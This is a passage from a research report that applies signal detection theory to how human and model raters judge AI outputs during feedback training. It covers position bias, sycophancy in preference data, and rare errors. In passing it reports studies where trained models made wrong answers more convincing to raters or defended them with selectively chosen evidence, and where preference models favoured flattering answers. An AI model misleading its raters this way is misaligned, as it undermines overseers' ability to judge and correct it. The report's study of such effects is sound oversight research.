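For example, a rater might pick the first answer 90% of the time when it is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The rater is then right 90% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, or 65% overall, and the simple formula gives a d′ of 0.54. Correcting for the bias toward the first answer raises d′ to 0.73, and without that bias the rater would be right 70% of the time. If raters relied more on position after feedback training, the simple formula would exaggerate their loss of sensitivity. *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (DeCarlo, 2012) extends the approach to more than two alternatives.

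Position bias is common among model judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed twelve judges pairs of answers in seven languages, then reversed the order of each pair. On average, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first answer both times in 45.7% of comparisons, while Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in only 2.2%.

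The human annotators in that study preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. This may be position bias, but only one person judged each pair, and in only one order, so answer A may have been better more often.

### A forced choice between people and models

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used a forced choice to test whether people can tell human writing from a model's. Participants read a short story about, for instance, deception or irony. They then saw two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half had to pick the model's answer and half the human one. All the answers were correct, so mistakes couldn't reveal the author. Each of the 3,824 participants made one judgment, and every pair appeared in both orders.

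Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ as z(P₁) − z(P₂), without dividing by √2. The table shows their values converted to the scale for single outputs, and the proportion correct that each implies for an unbiased rater.

| Model | Task | Reported d′ | d′ for single outputs | Implied proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Find the model | 1.36 | 0.96 | 75% |
| GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 0.78 | 71% |
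| GPT-5 | Find the model | 0.77 | 0.54 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 0.19 | 55% |

The two tasks are logically the same, since identifying one author also identifies the other. But people were better at identifying the model, so the wording of a forced choice can affect sensitivity. Raters might also do better or worse if asked "which answer is wrong?" instead of "which is right?".

People were also worse at telling human answers from GPT-5's than from GPT-4's, although the texts still contained clues. A statistical classifier using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. People still relied on length, which no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones. A similar classifier, trained on correct and incorrect outputs, could help show whether feedback training removes the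 signs of error or leaves signs that raters overlook.

Zhao and colleagues also used the models as judges, and GPT-4 had a strong position bias toward the first answer. When it was looking for the model's answer, its reported d′ was 0.79 and its criterion was −0.715. These values correspond to picking the first answer about 87% of the time when that was the correct choice and 63% when it was not.

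The averages are probably a little too low because each pair's d′ came from only four verdicts per order, and the log-linear correction capped it at 2.56. The cap matters most for GPT-5 as a judge, whose average was already 2.09 when the task was to find the model's answer.

### What comparisons leave out

Only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer can measure sensitivity to correctness. If a model is right 90% of the time and its two answers are independent, 81% of pairs contain two correct answers and 18% are mixed. Under the same assumption, a model that is right 35% of the time, like the starting programming model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, produces two wrong answers in 42% of pairs. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so mixed pairs are probably rarer than independence implies.

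When raters choose between two wrong answers, the reward model still learns to score the more convincing one higher. Researchers could test whether training makes mistakes more convincing by asking raters to compare wrong answers from the starting model and the trained model. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the curve for incorrect outputs rose by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations relative to the approval threshold. If the outputs caused that rise, raters should prefer the trained model's wrong answers in 61% to 66% of pairs. If raters had only lowered their threshold, the share should be near 50%.

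Preferences also depend on much more than correctness. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators rated 72.4% of pairs as tied on truthfulness but only 13.8% as tied on overall quality. So in at least 58% of pairs, they preferred one answer overall without finding it more truthful.

Clearer instructions can reduce this problem. In the protocol of *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators put correctness first and consider length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They can also answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". But "both bad / cannot judge" covers both pairs of wrong answers and pairs that nobody could judge reliably, so it doesn't show how many errors the annotators caught. The annotators also saw the reference answer, so their choices can't be used to measure unaided sensitivity.

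Researchers can't calculate a rater's false-positive rate from mixed pairs (one correct output and one incorrect), even with a perfect set of them. Raters A and B would make the same choices between outputs, even though A approves 40% of incorrect outputs and B approves 20%. To measure that rate, researchers also have to ask raters whether each output is acceptable on its own.

### From choices to rewards

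Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a reward r and assumes that

probability of preferring output 1 = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) places the Bradley-Terry model in a family of models dating back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In these models, a choice depends on the difference between two values. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* describes the signal detection version, in which noise alters the strength of each option and the person picks whichever is then strongest. For two options, the models differ mainly in the curve that turns a difference into a probability. A 65% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62 in the Bradley-Terry model, or a d′ of 0.54 in the signal detection model.

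When a reward model is trained only on comparisons, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change its predicted choices. The rewards therefore have no natural zero, just as forced choices involve no approval threshold. The model can rank two answers, but the comparisons don't establish how high a reward must be for an answer to be good enough to approve.

Training can also turn a weak preference into a strong one. In the idealised form of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr) and the results are rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and every correct answer has a reward 0.62 higher than every wrong one. After training, 65% of answers are correct with β = 1, and 96% are with β = 5. If raters favoured wrong answers by the same margin,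 4% would be correct with β = 5. With enough optimisation, whether raters favour right or wrong answers matters more than how strongly they favour them.

In practice, however, the rewards of good and bad answers overlap. Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimisation can favour a rare group of bad answers with extremely high rewards, even when good answers score higher on average. An experiment that reports only the average proportion correct could miss those answers.

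### Do people prefer agreeable mistakes?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known pairwise test of raters' sensitivity, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that convincingly agreed. Five judged each pair, without access to the internet or fact-checking tools. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

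The paper's most striking percentages describe a preference model (also called a reward model), not people. The preference model used to train Claude 2 preferred the flattering answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, and preferred it to an explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

This was a difficult test, because Sharma and colleagues used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each flattering answer. They reported both average choices and majority votes, which measure different things. If five independent raters each have a 65% chance of picking the truthful answer, their majority picks it 76% of the time, and applying the formula to the majority figure would give a d′ of 1.02 instead of 0.54.

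*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three larger sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from users of a public site, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A model judge labelled each answer for wrong agreement (failing to challenge a claim that needed correction) and wrong pushback (strongly challenging a valid claim).

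In 8.8% of HH-RLHF comparisons, only the preferred answer wrongly agreed, and in 6.4%, only the rejected answer did. The two answers had the same label in the other 84.8%. When the labels differed, people chose the wrongly agreeing answer 58% of the time.

The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer in each kind of mixed pair. The last two columns are rough estimates from the formulas for position bias, with the more agreeable answer in place of the answer shown first.

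| Dataset | Agreement was wrong | Pushback was wrong | d′ | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 59% | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 74% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

By these estimates, raters in HH-RLHF favoured answers that agreed with the user almost equally whether or not the agreement was warranted. Chatbot Arena users were more sensitive to whether it was warranted, but they also favoured agreement more. Swapping the order of the answers can't remove this bias towards agreement, because agreement is part of an answer's content.

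Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. This fairly describes the datasets as a whole, in which most pairs don't differ on either label. But in the pairs that do differ, raters gave little or no advantage to the answer that rightly challenged the user. The estimates assume that wrong agreement and wrong pushback are equally easy to notice, which may be false. The raters were also choosing the answer they preferred, not judging which was more accurate. The model judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples, and random errors in its labels would pull the percentages toward 50%.

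### How stable are the preferences?

Some labels may not express any lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PRISM, a dataset of such ratings, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to 19.9% of repeated or nearly identical items.

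Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of how harmful prompts are. Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent annotators may therefore be more lenient, although people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have less room to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences, but close comparisons may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The participants judged which answer they would rather receive, not which was correct.

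Signal detection theory predicts some inconsistency, since the same output can make a different impression on another day, and this inconsistency limits accuracy. If people had to choose one output from each pair and made the same choice again in 68% of pairs, they could be right at most 80% of the time on average, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.19. The limit for that study is less certain because its scale also allowed the answer "about the same".

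Unstable preferences don't invalidate a forced-choice d′ when a gold label exists, because each choice is still right or wrong, and pure guessing gives a d′ of zero. The objection is stronger for comparisons without a gold label, because a 60% preference could reflect a slight difference in quality or a habit of favouring certain wording, and a reward model can't separate the two using those choices alone.

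## How should partly correct answers be scored?

Signal detection measures require a gold label that marks each output as either correct or incorrect. Wen and colleagues counted a program as incorrect if it failed even one test. Their raters approved an incorrect program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the tests, but easily rejected one from the starting model that passed 58.3%, because its error was in a small, clearly separated function.

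Under the strict rule, approving the worse program is a false positive and rejecting the better one is a correct rejection. If a program only had to pass half of the tests, the better one would count as correct, and rejecting it would be a miss. The strict rule treats any program with a known failure as incorrect, whether it fails on one unusual input or on most inputs. That suits software that must work every time, but the false-positive rate then doesn't measure how bad the approved programs were.

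The share of tests passed is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on the choice of tests. If the answer to a problem is always yes or no, a program that prints "no" every time might pass half the tests.

### One answer, three cut-offs

Suppose a written answer makes 42 factual claims, 40 true and two false. It is one of 400 answers of the same length in a test. Raters approve 85 of the 100 answers with no false claims, 75 of the 100 with two, 50 of the 100 with six and 15 of the 100 with fifteen. The table shows how these verdicts are scored with three different cut-offs.

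| An answer is correct if | The answer with two false claims | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of its claims are true | Incorrect | 85.0% | 46.7% | 1.12 | −0.48 |
| at least 95% of its claims are true | Correct | 80.0% | 32.5% | 1.30 | −0.19 |
| at least 85% of its claims are true | Correct | 70.0% | 15.0% | 1.56 | +0.26 |

The raters' verdicts are the same in every row, but F drops by two-thirds, d′ rises by 0.44, and the raters go from appearing lenient to appearing strict. The strictest cut-off gives the lowest d′ because raters must then separate flawless answers from nearly flawless ones.

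The cut-off can also distort a comparison before and after training. Suppose training reduces the false claims in the worst 100 answers from fifteen each to two each, and raters approve each kind of answer as often as before. Under the strictest cut-off, F rises to 67% and d′ falls to 0.61, although the model has improved and the raters haven't changed. Researchers should therefore choose the cut-off before they collect verdicts, and publish the approval rate at each level of error so that readers can apply a different cut-off.

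### Judging each claim

Scoring claims instead of whole answers avoids the choice of cut-off. The best-known method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into short statements, checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. SAFE, a 2024 successor by Wei and colleagues, has a language model check each claim with web searches. Both methods grade the model, but researchers can grade raters in a similar way:

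1. Split each answer into claims.
2. Give every claim a gold label.
3. Ask raters to accept or reject each claim.
4. Calculate H from the true claims and F from the false ones.

If a rater accepts 38 of the 40 true claims in the example and one of the two false ones, H is 95% and F is 50%. An estimate of F from only two false claims is very unreliable, so the test needs many answers.

Claims from the same answer are not independent. An answer with the wrong birth year will probably give the wrong age too, and a rater who catches one error is likely to catch the other. A rater's trust in the writer can also affect every verdict on an answer. If verdicts on the true claims within an answer have a correlation of just 0.1, 4,000 true claims from 100 answers provide about as much information as 800 independent ones. Resampling whole answers instead of individual claims gives more accurate confidence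 intervals.

Simple claim counts also give every claim equal weight. Weighting claims by importance could fix this, but only if people agree on the weights. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. Without a written rubric, two models agreed barely more often than by chance, with a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric, a different pair reached 0.66.

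Scoring claims one at a time can miss faults that don't belong to any single claim. Wen and colleagues found that models sometimes defended a wrong answer with selected fragments of the passage, and the argument could mislead the reader even when every fragment was accurate. Judging claims separately may also make raters more careful than they are in ordinary feedback work, so F could be too low.

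### Letting an output be correct to a degree

Fuzzy signal detection theory treats the output as a whole but replaces the yes-or-no label with a number. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) illustrates this with air traffic control. Two aircraft officially conflict if they come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but in busy airspace a controller may have good reason to act at eight miles.

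Each output receives a value s between 0 and 1 for how correct it is. Each verdict receives a value r between 0 and 1 for how strongly the rater approves, which could be a confidence rating. One judgment can then contribute to several of the four outcomes:

hit = min(s, r)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

false positive = max(r − s, 0)

correct rejection = min(1 − s, 1 − r).

The hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of s, and the false-positive rate is the sum of the false positives divided by the sum of 1 − s. The table applies these formulas to the two programs, using the share of tests each program passes as s.

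| Program | s | r | Hit | Miss | False positive | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's, approved | 0.268 | 1 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.732 | 0 |
| Starting model's, rejected | 0.583 | 0 | 0 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.417 |

H is 0.268/0.851, or 31%, and F is 0.732/1.149, or 64%. Two programs are far too few to estimate d′, but the calculation shows that rejecting the better program, which counted as a success under the strict rule, now counts mostly as a miss.

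When raters give graded verdicts, a single judgment can count toward more outcomes. In an example from Szalma and Hancock's *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis* (2013), a trial with a signal value (s) of 0.67 and a response value (r) of 0.33 counts as one-third of a hit, one-third of a miss and one-third of a correct rejection. The example's five trials together give a hit rate (H) of 65% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 15%.

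The method depends on how researchers assign s. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can look somewhat arbitrary, though less so when s is based on something measurable. Test results are more measurable than an overall impression of an essay.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that the usual formulas for sensitivity apply to fuzzy rates. Szalma and Hancock questioned this because nobody had checked whether fuzzy data fit two bell curves of equal width. Their ROC analyses supported the assumption. They also found higher sensitivity with fuzzy scoring than with ordinary scoring when a stimulus's category was ambiguous.

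However, a higher score doesn't always mean better discrimination. Suppose half of the outputs are 90% correct, half are 10% correct, and a rater gives them all an r of 0.5. The formulas produce an H of 60%, an F of 40% and a d′ of 0.51, although the rater did not distinguish between the outputs. If every output were entirely right or entirely wrong, the same rater would have a d′ of zero. Researchers who use fuzzy scoring should therefore shuffle each rater's responses among the outputs, recalculate d′, and use the result as the chance baseline.

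### Credit only for finding the error

A rater can reject a wrong program for a bad reason, such as an ugly variable name, and ordinary scoring still counts it as a correct rejection. The same problem arises in radiology when a reader correctly calls a scan abnormal but points to healthy tissue. Free-response ROC analysis addresses this by having readers mark each suspicious spot and rate their confidence. A mark counts as correct only if it is close enough to a real abnormality.

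Suppose a rater reads 100 answers with two errors each, marks 120 of the 200 errors, and also marks 50 sound passages. The rater has found 60% of the errors and made 0.5 wrong marks per answer. Counting only the more confident marks applies a stricter threshold, and plotting the share of errors found against wrong marks per answer at several thresholds gives a curve. The number of wrong marks per answer has no upper limit, so the area under the whole curve is not an ordinary AUC. An answer also has no fixed number of places without an error, so there is no ordinary false-positive rate or d′.

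The method assumes that each error has a known location and that researchers can define a near miss. This works for a false date, but less well for a bug that a programmer could fix in several places or an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Simple statistical models of the curve also treat marks on the same case as independent, but a rater who has found one error may look harder for others, or stop looking.

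### Errors that leave nothing to mark

An omission has no location in an answer, and splitting the answer into claims doesn't reveal it either. Yet Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

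Fox and colleagues tested whether model judges notice omissions. They corrected notes against transcripts of the consultations, then made flawed copies with one error each. Of these copies, 293 omitted a fact and 202 added or altered a statement. Eight judge designs scored each note against its transcript. Depending on the design, the flawed copy scored lower than the corrected note in 79% to 94% of pairs for additions and alterations, but in only 50% to 63% for omissions, with ties counted as half. For the design that did best on omissions, the forced-choice formula gives a d′ of about 2.2 for additions and alterations and 0.5 for omissions.

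Telling the judges to look for missing information mostly made them stricter. In one design, approvals of notes with an omission fell from 90% to 60%, but approvals of complete notes also fell, from 91% to 68%. The criterion rose from −1.33 to −0.36, while d′ rose only from 0.04 to 0.23.

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. One system built this way rejected 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure rejected 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 1.2, so the two methods differ mainly in strictness. Fox and colleagues set both decision rules after the main run. On real notes from commercial products, both methods flagged a far higher share of the notes in which reviewers had found no errors.

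They didn't test people, but they collected published figures for human reviewers:

- Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual mistakes.
- Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.
- Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, with an average of 61.8%. This is an easier task, because the surrounding text can reveal the gap.
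- Two physicians reached 81% and 69% accuracy at deciding whether a clinical text contained a wrong statement.

The physicians who reviewed messages therefore approved about 67% to 75% of the flawed content. Fox and colleagues don't report how often these reviewers flagged sound text, so we can't calculate d′.

Researchers could measure this for raters by listing the facts a good answer must contain and asking the raters whether each one is there. Every fact then has a gold label, and H and F have their usual meaning. But the raters would know what to look for, so the result is probably an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted.

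### Confident writing and unmarked errors

Tone may also influence raters who mark errors. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with older models, such as Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B. The researchers told the models to write cautiously or assertively, and crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers also marked 300 examples themselves as an expert standard.

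The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. It assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real and that the expert sample was representative.

| Tone | Responses crowdworkers marked | Responses experts marked | Most errors crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

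Experts counted the most errors in assertive responses, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. If the assumptions hold, F was at least 91% for assertive responses and at least 43% for cautious ones. But the totals don't show which responses the crowdworkers marked, so assertiveness may have lowered their sensitivity, made them more lenient, or both.

The crowdworkers also had trouble distinguishing different kinds of error. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response with the wrong prompt, crowdworkers judged it less factual, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression can therefore affect verdicts on individual claims, which is another reason not to treat those verdicts as independent.

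### When the gold label is wrong

The experts in that study were its own authors. They knew the hypothesis and acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Reference answers written by independent professionals can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues used models to check 98 clinician-written notes against the transcripts, and reported at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

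Random label errors lower the measured d′ because they mix the two groups of outputs. Write a for the share of outputs labelled correct that are really incorrect, and b for the share labelled incorrect that are really correct. Then

measured H = (1 − a)H + aF

measured F = (1 − b)F + bH.

The measured gap between H and F is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. For example, raters with an H of 80% and an F of 20% have a d′ of 1.68. If a and b are both 10%, the measured rates are 74% and 26%, and d′ drops to 1.29.

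How much label errors distort d′ also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the labelling process mislabels 5% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of the outputs are correct, the raters' measured d′ is 1.48. If 90% are correct, about a third of the outputs labelled incorrect are really correct, and the same raters' measured d′ falls to 1.10. So when training improves the model, label errors alone could make raters appear less sensitive.

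Label errors can raise d′ if they coincide with the raters' own mistakes. When the people who write the gold labels and the raters both overlook a polished error, approving the answer counts as a hit. Labels based on automatic tests can lower d′. If a rater rejects a program because of a flaw that no test covers, the rejection counts as a miss.

To correct for label errors, researchers can recheck a random sample from each label group, estimate a and b, and solve the two equations for the true H and F. This assumes that label errors are unrelated to raters' verdicts. Rechecking only the outputs on which raters and labels disagree would bias the result in the raters' favour, because every corrected label would then match the rater's verdict.

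## What happens to raters as errors become rare?

If feedback training works, wrong answers become rarer, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in tasks such as searching luggage for weapons or scans for tumours. Raters look for errors, so a "miss" in that research corresponds to approving an incorrect output, which this report calls a false positive, and a "false alarm" corresponds to rejecting a correct output.

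### More misses, but the same sensitivity

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among overlapping photographs. When the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe's team had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. Misses increased considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) attribute this mainly to a shift in the criterion. False alarms fell as misses rose, as happens when people want stronger evidence before they report a weapon. A rater who wants stronger evidence of an error approves more outputs, both correct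 and incorrect, so the same shift appears as leniency, a fall in c.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets appeared in 1% to 30% of cases with their performance when targets appeared in about 50%. Low prevalence shifted the criterion toward "no target", with a standardised effect of 1.80. The difference in sensitivity was only 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the less precise studies found larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

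Some misses are motor errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who rarely see a target respond faster, and often know that they have just missed one. When they could correct their last response, they caught many of these mistakes. A rater who has clicked "approve" fifty times in a row could make the same kind of error, and an undo button would help. But motor errors can't explain every miss. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was adding short periods with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

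Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that people also give up sooner when targets are rare. This could matter more for raters than for people searching pictures. Someone who stops halfway through a long proof can't notice a mistake in the second half, however strict their threshold, so giving up early could lower d′ as well as c.

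### How lenient should a rater be?

A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should become more lenient as errors become rarer. Suppose an output makes an impression of strength x, and write f₁(x) and f₀(x) for the heights of the correct and incorrect curves at that point. Approval is the better bet if p × f₁(x) is greater than (1 − p) × f₀(x). The best threshold is therefore where the likelihood ratio β = f₁/f₀ equals (1 − p)/p. For curves of equal width, ln β = c × d′, so

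c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

The table shows what this rule implies for a rater with a d′ of 1.5.

| Base rate p | Best c | H | F | Wrong outputs approved per 1,000 judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 77% | 23% | 113 |
| 0.70 | −0.56 | 91% | 43% | 128 |
| 0.90 | −1.46 | 99% | 76% | 76 |
| 0.99 | −3.06 | over 99.9% | 99% | 10 |

F more than triples between the first row and the third, with no loss of sensitivity. This doesn't mean the rater is careless, since at a base rate of 90% this rater is right 91% of the time, compared with 77% for one who keeps c at zero. But a rater who approved everything unread would be right 90% of the time, so reading the outputs adds only about one percentage point of accuracy.

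The formula changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Write K_F for the cost of approving a wrong output and K_R for the cost of rejecting a correct one. Then

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × K_F/K_R] / d′.

When 90% of outputs are correct, the best criterion returns to zero if approving an incorrect output costs 9 times as much as rejecting a correct one. When 99% are correct, it has to cost 99 times as much. But raters are guided by their own costs, not the developer's. Wen and colleagues paid the same for approving a correct output as for rejecting an incorrect one, so their text raters would have earned the most by following the equal-cost formula. A developer who wants raters to stay strict as a model improves may have to pay more for each error caught.

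### Labelling rare cancer cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who label images to train AI. The labelers had to tell blast cells, which are cancerous, from other white blood cells.

In a reanalysis of two laboratory experiments with students, misses rose and false alarms fell as blast cells became rarer. In one experiment, 39 students judged blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% showed blasts. In the other, 57 students started with 50% blasts and then moved to either 10% or 90%. The students knew the share of blasts in each block but received no feedback after practice. At 10% blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. At 90%, students mislabelled more than half of the healthy cells.

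Developers often collect several verdicts and take the majority, but this helps only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If three people each independently catch an error with probability r, their majority catches it with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which is lower than r when r is below one half. In the 10% blocks, larger groups of students missed more blasts than single students did.

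The same arithmetic applies to the rater in the table who approves 76% of wrong outputs at a base rate of 90%. A majority of seven such raters, judging independently, would approve 94% of them. Rejecting any output with at least two objections would use information in the votes that the majority rule discards. F would drop to 48%, and the group would still reject fewer than 1% of correct outputs.

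#### The field experiment

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants each judged at least 200 images. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of those were blasts. The rest came with feedback, and either 20% or 50% of them were blasts. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

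When blasts made up 20% of both streams, individuals missed 35% to 40% of them and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. If we treat healthy cells as the correct outputs, F is 35% to 40% and H is 85% to 90%, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.5 and a c of about −0.4. The formula gives a best c of −0.92 for that d′ and a base rate of 80%, so these people were lenient, but not lenient enough to minimize their mistakes.

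When blasts made up 50% of the images with feedback, people missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, although blasts still made up only 20% of the images without feedback. Asking for probabilities did little to reduce individual error rates, but when blasts made up 20% of the images with feedback, it led to far fewer misses once the researchers averaged nine people's answers.

They also recalibrated the probabilities, using the feedback images as a guide. If q is the original probability and q* the corrected one, then

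ln[q*/(1 − q*)] = α ln[q/(1 − q)] + β.

Here β is a constant that moves every answer up or down, not the likelihood ratio, and α spreads the answers out or draws them together. When the researchers applied this correction to each person in the 20% condition, misses rose to about 60% and false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues describe this as a more extreme prevalence effect. The result is also close to the formula's recommendation of an F of 57% and an H of 95%. Overall accuracy improved slightly, but people who screen for cancer care more about misses than overall accuracy.

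Averaging nine of these corrected answers still left about 55% of blasts undetected. Correcting the average as well reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms still near 3%. Many blasts had averages a little below 50%, and the second correction moved them above it. Averaging had made blasts easier to separate from other cells, but the 50% cut-off was too high. A developer could use the same method on raters' verdicts if some of the outputs had gold labels.

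### A model that checks drafts

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested only models and varied what a checker believed about the error rate. A Claude model reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up the source of any figure. The instructions equated a lookup with 3 minutes of lost time and an undetected error with 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

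When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it followed these incentives closely. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upward it checked everything. Lijo then gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the finished briefs still had a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. These percentages imply that nine of the 12 faulty drafts still had an error after review, an F of 75%.

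The model corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one, so it had not lowered its standard of evidence. It let errors through because it didn't look up those lines. A checker that doesn't look can't tell good drafts from bad ones, so a loss of effort like this would lower sensitivity. Advice to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

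This evidence is about one model with explicit costs, not about people. As Lijo points out, it also doesn't test the low-prevalence effect, because when the model had the true rate, there were no faulty drafts at 2% and only one at 5%.

The human studies above used images, so applying their results to raters of model outputs is an inference. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with physicians, the AI's errors only ever became more common, so the results can't separate the effect of rare errors from the effects of tiredness or growing distrust.

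### When rarity makes people stricter

In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. People judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Similar changes occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change. As a model improved, raters who behaved this way would treat smaller and smaller flaws as errors, so both F and H would fall.

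Lyu and colleagues traced the contradiction to feedback. They had 51 people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and in each set the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. d′ barely changed in either case.

One proposed explanation is that people try to behave consistently but monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become more cautious. In a second experiment with shapes, people who had the feedback session first showed no concept change in the session without feedback, so a criterion can persist after the feedback that produced it is removed.

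Feedback may matter mainly because it tells people how rare the targets are. The students in Epping and colleagues' laboratory experiments received no feedback during the main task, yet they missed more blasts when blasts were rare, probably because they had been told the proportions. Similarly, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, adding targets to the search reduced misses even without feedback on them, apparently because people came to expect more targets.

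Raters who know that a model is usually right will probably become more lenient, whether they learned this from feedback or from the model's reputation. Concept change is more likely when raters don't know the error rate and the standard is vague, as when they judge whether an answer is "misleading". With a firmer standard, raters who get no feedback may keep the same criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blast cells in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback, but participants did not reliably shift in the other direction.

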